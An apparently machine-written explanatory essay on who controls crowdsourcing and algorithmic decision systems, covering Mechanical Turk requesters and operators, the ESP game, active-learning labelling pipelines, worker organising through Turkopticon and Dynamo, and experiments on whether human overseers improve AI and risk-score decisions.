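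A designer may not foresee what her own software will do. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based control of workflows for crowdsourcing*, call TurKontrol's voting policy "rather unexpected" and report that no human expert had predicted it. The program held no votes in the first two rounds, then more and more as the descriptions became harder to improve, but fewer again in the eighth. The designers still had a good deal of control because they had set the prices and the value of a good description. They could also look at the policy afterwards and change it, and they would have had much less control if they had never looked.

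### The requester and the operator

Requesters also face limits that other people set. They have to offer enough money to attract a worker. On Mechanical Turk they generally couldn't choose in advance who would answer a question, so the Washington team's programs had to assume that the next worker would be average. Amazon showed them little about a worker beyond her approval rate and how many tasks she had completed, and Weld and colleagues complain that this made it easy for spammers to look respectable. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) adds that each platform had its own rules and legal protections, if any, and that requesters needed considerable expertise to get good work out of a crowd.

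These limits are a good reason to treat the requester and the operator separately. Of the studies Robert reviewed, 92% used only controls that came from the requester. This figure reflects which controls researchers used and described, but it doesn't measure which party had more power. A platform's rules apply to every task on it, whether or not a study mentions them.

The operator decides which means of control are available. If Amazon had required payment for all completed work, requesters could not have penalized workers by withholding payment. According to Irani, the terms also classed workers as contractors, so requesters could set prices without regard to minimum-wage laws. Amazon could also close the platform. When it did so in September 2026, every requester had to find workers elsewhere.

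The requester controls the rules of its own pipeline, including the answers to the gold questions and the number of votes. The operator can still strongly influence those rules through its default settings. Bragg and colleagues note that CrowdFlower let requesters change the 80% cut-off but gave them very little advice on how to set it. If the social media company keeps the default, it has decided which answers count as correct, but the operator has decided how many gold questions a worker may miss.

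The requester has most of the control over the purpose of the work. The operator can ban a kind of task, but it may not know that the requester is training a classifier on the answers, or what the classifier will be used for next. A firm that both runs the platform and commissions the work controls the purpose as well as both sets of rules. Amazon was in this position when it first built Mechanical Turk to find duplicate product pages on its own website.

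## The view that nobody is in control and the system pursues its own goal

Some systems behave in ways that neither their users nor their designers chose. *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, by Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo, concludes that such a system has "no homunculus in charge", meaning no little person inside who makes the decisions. Its behaviour results from interactions between software and many people, and it may serve a goal that none of those people has.

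Their argument depends on how they define four terms. An *agent* is any system that can act on its surroundings and change them. It is *autonomous* if its internal states determine what it does, in a way that depends on its past and present interactions with its surroundings. It is *heteronomous* if an outside controller chooses its actions, like an assembly-line worker who follows precise instructions. A *goal-driven* agent is autonomous and brings about some outcome more often than chance would, so an observer can describe it as choosing whatever best serves that outcome.

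These definitions are easy to meet. A thermostat counts as autonomous because the temperature of the room determines whether it switches the heating on. An agent can also be autonomous when its goal comes from outside. Eels all migrate to the Sargasso Sea, but each finds its way there according to its own situation. So an autonomous system, in this sense, may still have an owner who set its goal.

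Cristianini and colleagues also use "social machine" more broadly than Berners-Lee did, including assembly lines and bureaucracies, which are much older than the web. They don't share his hope that people will do the creative part. A worker on an assembly line can't control the overall process and doesn't need to know what it produces. On this view, the people in a social machine don't control the whole.

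### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised in 1954), he wrote that organisations such as armies, corporations and government bureaus can use people as "cogs and levers and rods". He thought people used this way really are parts of a machine, even though made of flesh and blood.

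But Wiener thought these machines still left somebody in charge. In 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, imagined a machine that would govern a state by predicting how people would behave. Wiener replied that such a machine was much too crude to take control by itself. He feared that a few people would use it to control everyone else.

By 1960 Wiener was more worried about machines that learn. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) described programs that played checkers better than their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. The programmer could not foresee their tactics, or even how much weight they would give to different features of the game. Wiener concluded that the programs had escaped their maker's complete control. He added that neither the designer nor the operator of such a machine really understands many of the steps by which it reaches its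 conclusions.

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and cybernetician, contributed the idea that a system can have a purpose nobody gave it. His maxim was that the purpose of a system is what it does, so an observer should infer the purpose from the system's actions, not from what its designers or managers say about it. Quality Digest explains that it makes no sense to claim a purpose that a system consistently fails to achieve. If a complaints department never settles a complaint but does get customers to give up, its purpose is to get them to give up.

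The maxim is useful for guarding against taking official descriptions at face value, but it can't show that nobody is in control, because the manager may have wanted the complaints department to work exactly as it does.

### The ESP game

Cristianini and colleagues use as their model case a game that people play for fun while producing something useful. The best known is the ESP game, which went online in August 2003. As von Ahn and Dabbish explain in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), the software pairs two strangers at random and shows them the same image. They can't communicate or see each other's guesses. When both have typed the same word, they score points and move to the next image. They have two and a half minutes to label 15 images. The software keeps the matching word as a label and makes it "taboo" when the image comes up again, so the next pair has to agree on a different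 one.

The players describe the image even though nobody asks them to. In four months, 13,630 people produced about 1.27 million labels for 293,760 images. Von Ahn and Dabbish then showed 20 labelled images to 15 people who had not played. On average, these people said they would use 85% of an image's words to describe it to someone who couldn't see it, and that fewer than 2% had nothing to do with the image.

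An example shows why players who care only about points type accurate words. Ana sees a picture of a German shepherd and thinks of "dog" and "shepherd". Suppose 80% of people think of "dog" and 30% think of "shepherd", independently, and her partner types the more common word first if he thinks of both.

- If Ana types "dog" first, her chance of an immediate match is 80%.
- If she types "shepherd" first, she matches immediately only if her partner thought of "shepherd" but not of "dog". The chance of that is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%.
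- Once each has typed two words, her chance of having matched is 1 − 0.2 × 0.7, or 86%, whichever word she began with.

Every match earns the same points and the clock is running, so Ana and her partner should both start with "dog". Jain and Parkes (2013) prove a general version of this in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*. If one player types words from the most common to the rarest, the other's best reply is to do the same. This makes the pair of strategies an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

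Players have a reason to look at the picture only because it is all they have in common. If they could agree in advance to type "a" every time, they would score far more and the labels would be worthless. Von Ahn and Dabbish therefore had the server start games only once every 30 seconds, so that friends could not get paired by logging in together. If players suddenly began agreeing faster, suggesting mass cheating, the server could pair them with recordings of earlier games instead of with each other.

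The rules that made the labels accurate also made them dull. Jain and Parkes show that players do best when they don't think hard, because searching for unusual words slows them down. Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic, in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, found that players tended to choose obvious labels, which a program could often guess from the labels already there. Jain and Parkes report that a program by Weber's team, which did not use the image, matched a human player 81% of the time on images with at least one taboo word.

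By Beer's maxim, the purpose of the game was to collect obvious labels, which nobody had wanted. The players wanted points and the designers wanted useful descriptions. This is the best evidence in the example for a goal that belongs to the system alone.

Von Ahn and Dabbish designed the game to label most of the images on the web. They controlled this larger purpose, even though the players did not. They calculated that 5,000 people playing day and night could give every image in Google's index one label within 31 days.

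### Recommender systems

Recommender systems suggest what to watch, read or buy. Many use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will choose from what similar people have chosen. Suppose 100 people finished a cooking video, and 40 of them then watched a review of kitchen knives while 10 watched an interview with the cook. The software offers the knife review to the next viewer. If she watches it, her choice becomes one more reason to offer it to the viewer after her.

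A viewer who only wanted something to watch may not know that her click has helped to choose for someone else. The software may work to keep people on the site for as long as possible, because the company sells advertising. Her click helps it do that, just as a player's guess helps to label an image. She didn't choose the goal, and she can't change it by clicking on something else, since the software learns from that click too.

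The company chose the goal but not each recommendation, and it may not have foreseen their combined effect. Because the software rarely offers the interview, it gets little evidence about whether people would like it, so a small early difference between two videos can grow into a large one. With millions of users and videos, such loops can make a false story popular or show people only opinions they already hold, even if no engineer intended this.

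The ESP game is easier to steer than a social network because its designers could work out in advance how a selfish player would respond to a rule. Economists call this mechanism design and also use it for auctions. Defenders of the view that nobody is in control point out that no general method exists for designing the behaviour of a whole social network this way.

The same defenders don't apply their claim to every system that sends tasks to people. They say crowdsourcing platforms such as Mechanical Turk are often heteronomous, because someone outside the system decides which tasks people do. Crowdsourcing workers receive instructions and may never learn the goal, while a recommender is given a goal without being told how to reach it. The social media company's labelling pipeline is heteronomous by this test, because the company picked the posts and set the rules.

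### When a labelling pipeline would count as autonomous

The company could hand those decisions to software one at a time. Software could choose which posts to label, which workers to ask and when to stop asking. It could then retrain the classifier on the answers and use the new classifier to choose the next posts. Engineers call this loop active learning. The usual method is to ask people about the posts on which the current classifier is least certain, because those answers should improve it the most.

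*Engineering Crowdsourced Stream Processing Systems* (Imran, Lykourentzou and colleagues, 2013) explains why someone would combine people and software in one system. During Hurricane Sandy, people posted up to 16,000 tweets a minute, far too many for workers to read. A classifier alone would not be enough either, because one trained on messages about one epidemic might fail on the next. People will use different words if birds spread the first disease and camels spread the second. In the designs the paper discusses, software filters the messages, turns some of them into questions, assigns these to people and combines the answers, which can then train the classifier. The paper's own example, AIDR, sorted social media messages during emergencies. It was more accurate than software alone and needed much less human work than crowdsourcing alone.

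Active learning changes which errors workers can correct. Suppose that 10,000 new posts arrive and the company can pay people to label 1,000 of them. The classifier gives each post a probability of being abusive, and the software picks the 1,000 posts closest to 50%. Of the 10,000 posts, 300 harmlessly quote a violent song lyric, but the classifier gives each one a 97% probability of being abusive. Workers see none of these 300, whereas a random sample of 1,000 posts would have included about 30 that they could have marked "keep". The software removes all 300 and retrains the classifier on labels for other posts, so the classifier may give similar posts the same high probability next time.

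No worker made that mistake, and no manager decided that people should never check song lyrics. The company chose the selection rule, but the posts the rule skipped depended on what the classifier had already learned.

Some of these steps were in commercial use in 2025 and 2026. Until Mechanical Turk closed, its software helped choose workers and could reassign tasks. The University of Washington's programs also decided when to stop asking workers, but they were research systems. It is harder to establish how many commercial pipelines now also choose their own items and retrain on the answers, since workers can't tell from a post why they are seeing it. Recommender systems routinely do both, choosing what to show each user and learning from the response.

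A labelling pipeline that did all of this would be autonomous in the way a thermostat is. A householder doesn't decide when the heating comes on, but she can turn up the dial. Similarly, the pipeline's choices would depend on its own state and the answers it had received, but the company would still have decided that posts are either "remove" or "keep", how much to spend on labels, and what to do with the trained classifier.

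### Unpredictable systems can still have an off switch

The company can still have control over the song lyrics even though it failed to predict them. If it reserved 100 of the 1,000 labels for posts chosen at random, about three lyrics would reach workers in each round. That would probably be enough to expose the problem within a few rounds, if somebody compared the workers' answers with the classifier's. The company can foresee that this check will find mistakes that active learning would miss, though not which ones, so it exercises control at the level of rules when it decides whether to run the check.

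The ESP game shows how much a designer can change in this way, at least in theory. Jain and Parkes work out what would happen if players got more points for matching on rarer words and speed no longer mattered. Ana would then start with "shepherd", because "dog" might end the round with fewer points. When a few words are very common and most are rare, as in English, some scoring schemes also make it worthwhile for players to think harder.

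Google ran its own version of the game, Google Image Labeler, which gave more points for more descriptive labels. According to Jain and Parkes, Weber and colleagues thought the difference in points was too small, since players still produced a lot of colours, synonyms and generic words. So Google's attempt to redesign the system only partly worked, but stopping it was easy. Google (2011) announced the end of Image Labeler in two sentences of a notice about products it was closing.

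Wiener saw that an off switch may not be enough, because people may not know when they need to use it. He imagined a man who owns a bottle factory and programs it for maximum productivity. The owner can stop the machines at any time, but unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

Speed makes this worse. Suppose the company's classifier judges 10,000 posts an hour and a retraining error makes it wrongly remove 1% of them. If a moderator reviews a sample once a week, the classifier may remove 16,800 harmless posts before anyone notices, even though the company could have switched it off in a minute. This seriously limits the company's control, but daily checks would reduce the problem. The view that nobody is in control is most convincing where no practical check would have caught the problem in time.

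### Whether anyone is responsible

The claim that nobody is in control is also convenient for operators. Cristianini and colleagues suggest that companies' trouble limiting misinformation may be an effect of this kind of technology. A company could cite that in its defence even if it had chosen to reward whatever kept people on the site longest and had rejected a less profitable setting.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the defence its most careful form in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold the manufacturer or operator of a machine responsible for what it does because we assume they can know and control its behaviour. When a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, they can't predict what it will do, even in principle. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold them responsible for behaviour they had too little control over, and since the machine can't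 be held responsible either, nobody can.

This doesn't give operators a general excuse. Matthias thinks society must either stop using such machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close, so his argument can equally support keeping them out of use. The argument also seems to require too much foresight before it holds anyone responsible. The owner of an aggressive dog doesn't know whom it will bite, or when, but she knows it may bite someone if she lets it off the lead. Similarly, the social media company can know that a classifier which chooses its own questions will probably have blind spots, even if it doesn't know that song lyrics are one of them. If the company had an affordable way to look for blind spots and didn't use it, it is partly responsible for its own ignorance.

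A harder case is a company that checks carefully and still causes a kind of harm nobody had foreseen. It would be unfair to blame its engineers, but also to leave the victims with no one to turn to. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List addresses this problem by comparing AI systems to organisations. We already treat a company or a court as an agent with its own aims, partly because a group's judgement can differ from those of its members. We also hold companies responsible, sometimes when no single employee is to blame. List argues that an artificial system could in principle be responsible in a similar way, but only if it could make moral judgements about its options and act on them, as well as pursue a goal.

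The labelling pipeline can become better at predicting "remove" and "keep", but it can't consider whether it ought to be removing posts at all. Managers at the company that runs it can consider that question, hear objections, change the goal or shut the pipeline down, and a court can order the company to pay. The company therefore remains a good candidate for blame and the pipeline a poor one, even if the pipeline pursues a goal of its own in Beer's sense.

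List suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents or if someone else has accepted liability. To meet the second condition, the social media company would have to agree in advance to answer for wrongful removals, including those nobody there could have predicted.

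## The view that workers hold part of the control

Requesters can usually replace any one worker, but workers interpret the instructions, choose which tasks to take and talk to one another outside the platform. Defenders of a fourth view say this gives workers part of the control, especially when many of them act together.

### What one worker can decide

Instructions often leave gaps. *Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork* (Silberman, Irani and Ross, 2010) quotes a Mechanical Turk worker whose example was a task that came with a child's crayon drawing and involved finding an item for sale on Amazon. Workers who take such a task have to guess what the requester wants, and a wrong guess can lower their approval rating.

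Sometimes the worker understands the job better than the requester does. Irani and Silberman (2016), in *Stories We Tell About Labor*, imagine a worker translating English phrases into Italian for a startup that knows little about translation. The startup can count the phrases, but it relies on her to judge whether an Italian would say them, so she has a good deal of control over the result.

A worker can also refuse a task, but then someone else will probably do it. Giving wrong answers in protest doesn't work either, because the requester's checks filter them out, as Irani and Silberman (2013) point out in *Turkopticon*. Refusing can even help the policy a worker objects to. Suppose half the workers in the social media case would keep posts that quote a slur and half would remove them. If everyone in the first group refuses the job on principle, all the remaining votes are for removal.

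Workers can choose between requesters, but a 2015 study found that 10% of requesters posted 98% of the tasks. In *Operating an employer reputation system*, Silberman and Irani cite this study and describe workers who stayed with a large requester after a pay cut because finding another reliable requester would have taken too long.

### Turkopticon

Mechanical Turk showed requesters a worker's approval rate, but it didn't show workers how often a requester rejected work. In 2008 Irani and M. Six Silberman posted a task that asked workers to write their own "bill of rights". Of the 67 people who answered, 35 felt that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, and 26 wanted faster payment.

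The two then built Turkopticon, a website and browser extension launched in January 2009. Workers rated requesters from one to five on pay, speed of payment, fairness and communication. The extension showed the average ratings beside each task in Amazon's list, so workers could check a requester before accepting a task. Turkopticon let workers watch employers, and its name plays on the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates behave because a guard might be watching.

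By January 2016, workers had posted 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters. A small group did much of the reviewing. About 1,000 people posted reviews in an average month. Most wrote only one, while one or two wrote more than 100.

The best evidence that the reviews mattered is an experiment economists ran in 2014. Silberman and Irani report that requesters with good ratings attracted workers nearly twice as fast as those with bad ratings. Effective wages were also about 40% higher with well-rated requesters, but this doesn't show that reviews raised pay, since requesters who paid well would have earned good ratings anyway.

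Some requesters also said that the prospect of bad reviews affected how they posted tasks and judged the results. One found it practically impossible to get good work once a requester had a bad rating. If a requester rejects less work because she fears a bad review, workers have together changed one of her rules, which no single worker could have done by refusing a task.

Workers could misuse this power. Some threatened requesters with bad reviews unless they paid for work that both sides knew was poor. After one worker posted a graduate student's personal details, the student received threatening messages, sometimes dozens in a day. Requesters cheated too, by reviewing themselves, and Turkopticon had no way to check that a reviewer was really a worker. Its makers had to decide what to delete. Silberman and Irani concede that Turkopticon, like the platforms it criticised, concentrated power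 in a small group of operators.

Amazon had complete records of how often each requester rejected work. At least one worker asked it to publish them, but by 2016 it had not. In an interview published by the German trade union IG Metall, Turkopticon's makers said they had hoped to prompt Amazon to build its own ratings. Instead, Amazon executives said that "the community handles the problems". The workers may have made it easier for Amazon to keep its rules unchanged by making the platform more tolerable.

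### Who gets the credit

Journalists liked Turkopticon, and one headline called it "Union 2.0". Workers who followed the coverage objected that it always showed technologists creating a digital sweatshop and other technologists coming to the rescue. Irani and Silberman came to agree with them and named the pattern the "design savior complex".

The story left out what workers had built. They ran forums where they shared good tasks, taught newcomers, told requesters about faulty instructions and sometimes coordinated refusals. They also wrote most of the software that experienced workers used. A worker called Miku kept a copy of Turkopticon online for when the main server was slow, and its makers didn't find out until 2013.

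Kristy Milland, who ran the forum Turker Nation, noticed that articles about people earning a dollar or two an hour could also do harm, because the articles attracted new requesters who expected to pay that little.

Irani and Silberman began refusing to help journalists who wouldn't interview workers. They also turned down a startup's offer to buy Turkopticon because workers had created much of its value by writing the reviews. The article *From Critical Design to Critical Infrastructure* adds that Turkopticon was never meant to solve the problems of crowdsourcing.

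Their criticism matters because if two designers had rescued a passive workforce, Turkopticon would show only that designers have control. The reviews, forums and software are better evidence that workers can change a system from outside it.

### Dynamo

Reviews help workers choose individual tasks but not agree on a demand. In *We Are Dynamo* (2015), Salehi, Irani and colleagues describe a website built to help workers reach such an agreement. They spent over a year on workers' forums and talked with more than 100 workers, many of whom feared that Amazon would suspend them for organising.

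Dynamo therefore let people join without giving their names. A worker with more than 100 approved tasks did a short task on Mechanical Turk and received a one-time code. She then picked a randomly generated name, such as "light_dragonfly", and the site kept no record linking it to her Amazon account. Anyone could propose an idea in 140 characters, and the idea became a campaign once it had 25 votes in favour and more for than against.

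The first campaign produced guidelines on how academics should treat the workers they hire for research. By 2015, 171 workers and 45 requesters had signed them. Those 45 were a small share of the tens of thousands of requesters on the platform, though most requesters were not academics. Milland organised another campaign, in which workers wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to show that they were people and not software. The Atlantic and the Financial Times covered it, this time with workers as the organisers.

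Some of the other efforts stalled because nobody had time to work out the next step. Others broke down in arguments, often after someone tried to avoid a delay by acting before everyone agreed. Forum members easily raised about $200 for a family at Christmas, since each person could choose whether to give. Acting together on pay was harder because some workers feared that higher wages would drive requesters away.

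Salehi and colleagues got campaigns moving again by setting deadlines, suggesting steps that people could easily undo, and restating angry posts in neutral language. This took a lot of work from someone the others trusted. Organising also depended on Amazon's software. In November 2015, one of Dynamo's developers told Silberman and Irani that Amazon had disabled the technique the site used to check that its members were workers. Whether or not Amazon meant to target Dynamo, it could change the conditions for organising without consulting anyone.

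### Campaigns and lawsuits

Turkopticon became a worker-led non-profit after a decision in 2019 that it could be more than a review site. One of its main campaigns opposed mass rejections. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a requester called AI Insights that rejected all the work it received, without explanation. Some workers had done hundreds of tasks, and Amazon declined to step in.

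The rejections hurt these workers beyond the lost pay, because most requesters wanted an approval rating of at least 99%, and a rating recovers slowly after it falls. If a worker has 9,950 approvals out of 10,000 tasks and one requester rejects 300 more tasks, she needs 24,700 approvals in a row to get back to 99%.

More than 1,000 people signed Turkopticon's petition to limit how many rejections could count against a worker, a rule change that only Amazon could make. If only ten of those 300 rejections had counted, her rating would have stayed at 99.4%. The campaign was still going when Turkopticon decided to help data workers on every platform, as Kauffman announced in *Breaking News*.

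Amazon also controlled whether people could work at all. According to 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They're Locked Out of Their Work*, about 30 people told Turkopticon that they had lost access to their accounts, some of which still held money. The group raised funds for them, and in 2025 it worked with the Alphabet Workers Union and other organisations on research and advocacy. But Amazon's closure notice, which FlowingData quotes, attributes the decision to shut Mechanical Turk to the company's own "assessment".

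In 2012 Christopher Otey, a CrowdFlower worker from Oregon, brought a class action against the firm. He argued that it controlled its workers so closely that they were legally employees, and that it owed them the minimum wage. The case ended in a settlement in July 2015, which left the question open. In 1985, American courts had ruled that people who looked up telephone numbers at home for a company called DialAmerica were employees, even though it paid them by the task and called them contractors.

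Otey's argument fits the view that operators are in control, since he needed to show that the workers had little control. If a court had accepted his argument, the workers would have gained a say over pay that they couldn't get by choosing tasks.

### Workers who use language models

Workers can also hand a task to a language model without telling the requester. To find out how common this was, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar per task to summarise a medical paper's abstract in about 100 words. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries by 44 workers, all from around June 1, 2023.

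The researchers then trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an earlier study and others they generated with ChatGPT. It was right on 99% of test examples. It judged 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) to be machine-written, or 15 (33%) with a stricter threshold. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 31% to 61% for the higher estimate and 20% to 45% for the lower one.

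Records of what workers typed and pasted support the result. Five summaries contained no pasted text, and the classifier labeled all five human-written. Another 13 contained pasted text but had little in common with the original abstract, so the pasted text probably came from elsewhere. Even under the stricter threshold, the classifier labeled ten of those 13 machine-written.

Veselovsky and colleagues chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a language model, so the share may be lower for other work. The figures also date from six months after ChatGPT came out. Models have become much better since then, but requesters have had time to look for countermeasures, so a requester in 2026 can't assume the same share applies to her workers.

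Paying by the task encourages workers to use language models. The researchers paid $1 for a summary they expected to take four minutes, which works out at $15 an hour. A worker who pastes the abstract into a model and finishes in one minute earns $60 an hour.

A requester who doesn't know that workers are using a model may draw the wrong conclusions. The summarising task came from a study of how information gets lost when people pass a message along. If a model writes a third of the summaries, the results no longer describe only people. Similarly, a company that hires workers to check a model's output may be paying for the model to check its own work.

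Hidden automation can also undermine voting. Suppose 40% of the workers in the social media case paste every post into the same model and click whatever it suggests, and the model always gives the same answer to the same post. At least two of the three voters will then be using the model on about 35% of posts (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³). The model's answer decides the result on those 3,500 posts however the third person votes, but the company records three human votes.

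Gold questions may not catch workers who copy a model's answers. If the model follows the company's written policy on 95% of posts, these workers will nearly always pass. Asking workers for their reasons might help more, because a worker who copied her answer may have none of her own to give. Allen, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *Power-up! What Can Generative Models Do for Human Computation Workflows?*, note that a requester can ask a worker to explain her answer but has no equally good way to question a model.

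The worker controls whether a person judges the post at all. But if she copies every answer from the model, she gives up control over what the answer is. Much of that control passes to the model's developer, who may not know that the company's pipeline exists.

### Could workers refuse a purpose?

Workers can refuse a task because of its purpose only if they know that purpose. Large companies sometimes used Mechanical Turk under other names. Silberman and Irani report that LinkedIn had business cards transcribed through an intermediary under the name "Oscar Smith", and that a Google speech recognition project appeared as "Project Endor". Workers could share what they knew on a forum, but they could learn little from the name on a task.

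Even if they found out, a boycott would need a lot of support. Suppose 1,000 workers share the social media company's 30,000 answers equally and spend ten seconds on each post. If half refuse, each of the others has 30 more posts to judge, which takes five minutes. The Italian translators would have a better chance, because fewer people could replace them.

Silberman and Irani suggest that workers could own and manage a platform together. The workers would then control the platform's rules, including whether a requester may reject work without giving a reason. The requester would still decide what to do with the results, but the workers could require the requester to tell them the purpose of a job before they vote on whether to take it.

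## Does a person at the decision point change the outcome?

Whether an overseer improves a machine's results depends on how often she corrects its mistakes, how often she overturns its correct decisions, and how good the machine is on its own.

Suppose the social media company's classifier judges 10,000 posts and gets 10% of them wrong. A moderator reviews every decision, catching 30% of the mistakes and wrongly overturning 5% of the correct decisions.

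- Of the 1,000 mistakes, she corrects 300 and leaves 700.
- Of the 9,000 correct decisions, she overturns 450.
- That makes 1,150 mistakes in total, so the error rate has risen from 10% to 11.5%.

The reviewer is six times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, but she sees nine right decisions for every wrong one, so on average she overturns three right decisions for every two wrong ones.

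To find the break-even point, let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that she catches, and f the share of its correct decisions that she overturns. The error rate after her review is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f. This is lower than e only if

c / f > (1 − e) / e.

When e is 10%, the right-hand side is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, so the share of errors she catches must be more than nine times the share of correct decisions she overturns. If she overturns 5% of the correct decisions, she has to catch more than 45% of the errors. This means more than half of her reversals must be right, but only 300 of this moderator's 750 reversals were right.

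The more accurate a machine is, the harder it is for a human reviewer to improve on its decisions. If the machine errs in only 1% of cases, a reviewer who overturns 2% of its correct decisions adds more errors than she removes, even if she catches every mistake. Michigan's MIDAS program would have been much easier to improve on, because 93% of the fraud accusations it made without human involvement were wrong. A reviewer who decided those cases by coin toss would have gotten only about half of them wrong.

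This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If leaving a machine's mistake in place does twice as much harm as overturning a correct decision, the ratio the moderator needs falls from 9 to 4.5. Her ratio is 6, so she would then be worth having.

### Experiments with risk scores

Many American judges see a computer's estimate of the risk when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people on Mechanical Turk to make similar estimates. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to be arrested again or miss a court date. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew what each one did afterwards. Some participants also saw a risk score that a program had calculated from the defendant's age, alleged offence and record.

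People who didn't see the score wrongly predicted trouble for 17.7% of the defendants who caused none. The rate was 14.8% for people who saw the score and 10.1% for the score alone. The order was the same on a measure that also penalised people for missing defendants who did cause trouble. So the score helped people, but they would have done better to copy it. Only 24% of those who saw the score beat it on their own 25 cases. They also couldn't tell how accurate the score had been, and the more confident people were in their own predictions, the worse they did.

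The participants introduced a racial bias as well. The program didn't use race, but the profiles mentioned it. Participants went above the score in 30% of their predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Green and Chen trace this gap to features such as prior convictions, which were more common among the black defendants. The score already took convictions into account, so participants were in effect counting them twice.

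These were laypeople who saw almost the same facts as the program, so they had little to add. A judge hears from lawyers and may learn things the score leaves out. Real judges often depart from scores too. Kentucky made risk scores compulsory in pretrial decisions in 2011. According to Green and Chen, the tool recommended release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, and then began to fall back.

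The Kentucky judges clearly had control over who went free. We can't easily tell whether they used it well, because nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Green (2021) thinks American judges usually make decisions worse when they override scores. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* cites evidence from several places that judges often jail people the tool would release, and often treat black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

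Green also reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, and another 14 stress the official's freedom to disagree. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it. He concludes that the policies rest on the assumption that people can reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that most research contradicts this.

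### What hundreds of experiments found

The largest reviews report more mixed results than Green does. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

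The review expresses each difference as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations and so lets researchers compare studies that used different tests. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person worsened the results (g = −0.54).

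Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the bird task, the AI made 27 mistakes in every 100 answers, and people working with it made 10. The participants must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes, or 63%, and more if they also overturned some correct answers. On the hotel reviews, participants overturned more correct answers than wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment.

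Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. They found a similar pattern in 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so the agents may have made undetected errors.

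Both reviews mostly support having a person oversee an AI rather than work without one. They suggest that she will probably lower the average quality, however, compared with an AI working alone that does the task better than she does. Results varied a great deal between experiments in both reviews, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular workplace. In the 2026 review, crowd workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, so experiments on Mechanical Turk may underestimate how much AI helps professionals.

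### Can overseers stop discrimination?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

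The researchers had recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. These applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done more sums or repaid more money.

About a third of the professionals decided alone, and the rest received recommendations from one of two programs. The "generic" program took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" program ignored both. The researchers told participants which program they had, and warned users of the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those users followed its recommendations in 55% of cases, as often as others followed the fair program's, according to a conference abstract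 by Gaudeul and colleagues.

The professionals rejected the advice in nearly half of cases, so blind trust can't be the whole explanation. Some overrode the fair program to suit their own preferences. Users of that program showed less gender bias in their choices, but no less bias about nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

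The rules of the experiment may have encouraged this, since nobody earned anything extra for treating applicants fairly. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. An employer that gave such guidance and rewarded people for following it might get different results from the same staff.

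Biased advice can also bias people's choices. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people picked three of five candidates to interview. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and their names and affiliations hinted at their race. When a simulated AI gave biased recommendations, people's choices tended to show the same bias.

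### Approving what an AI agent does

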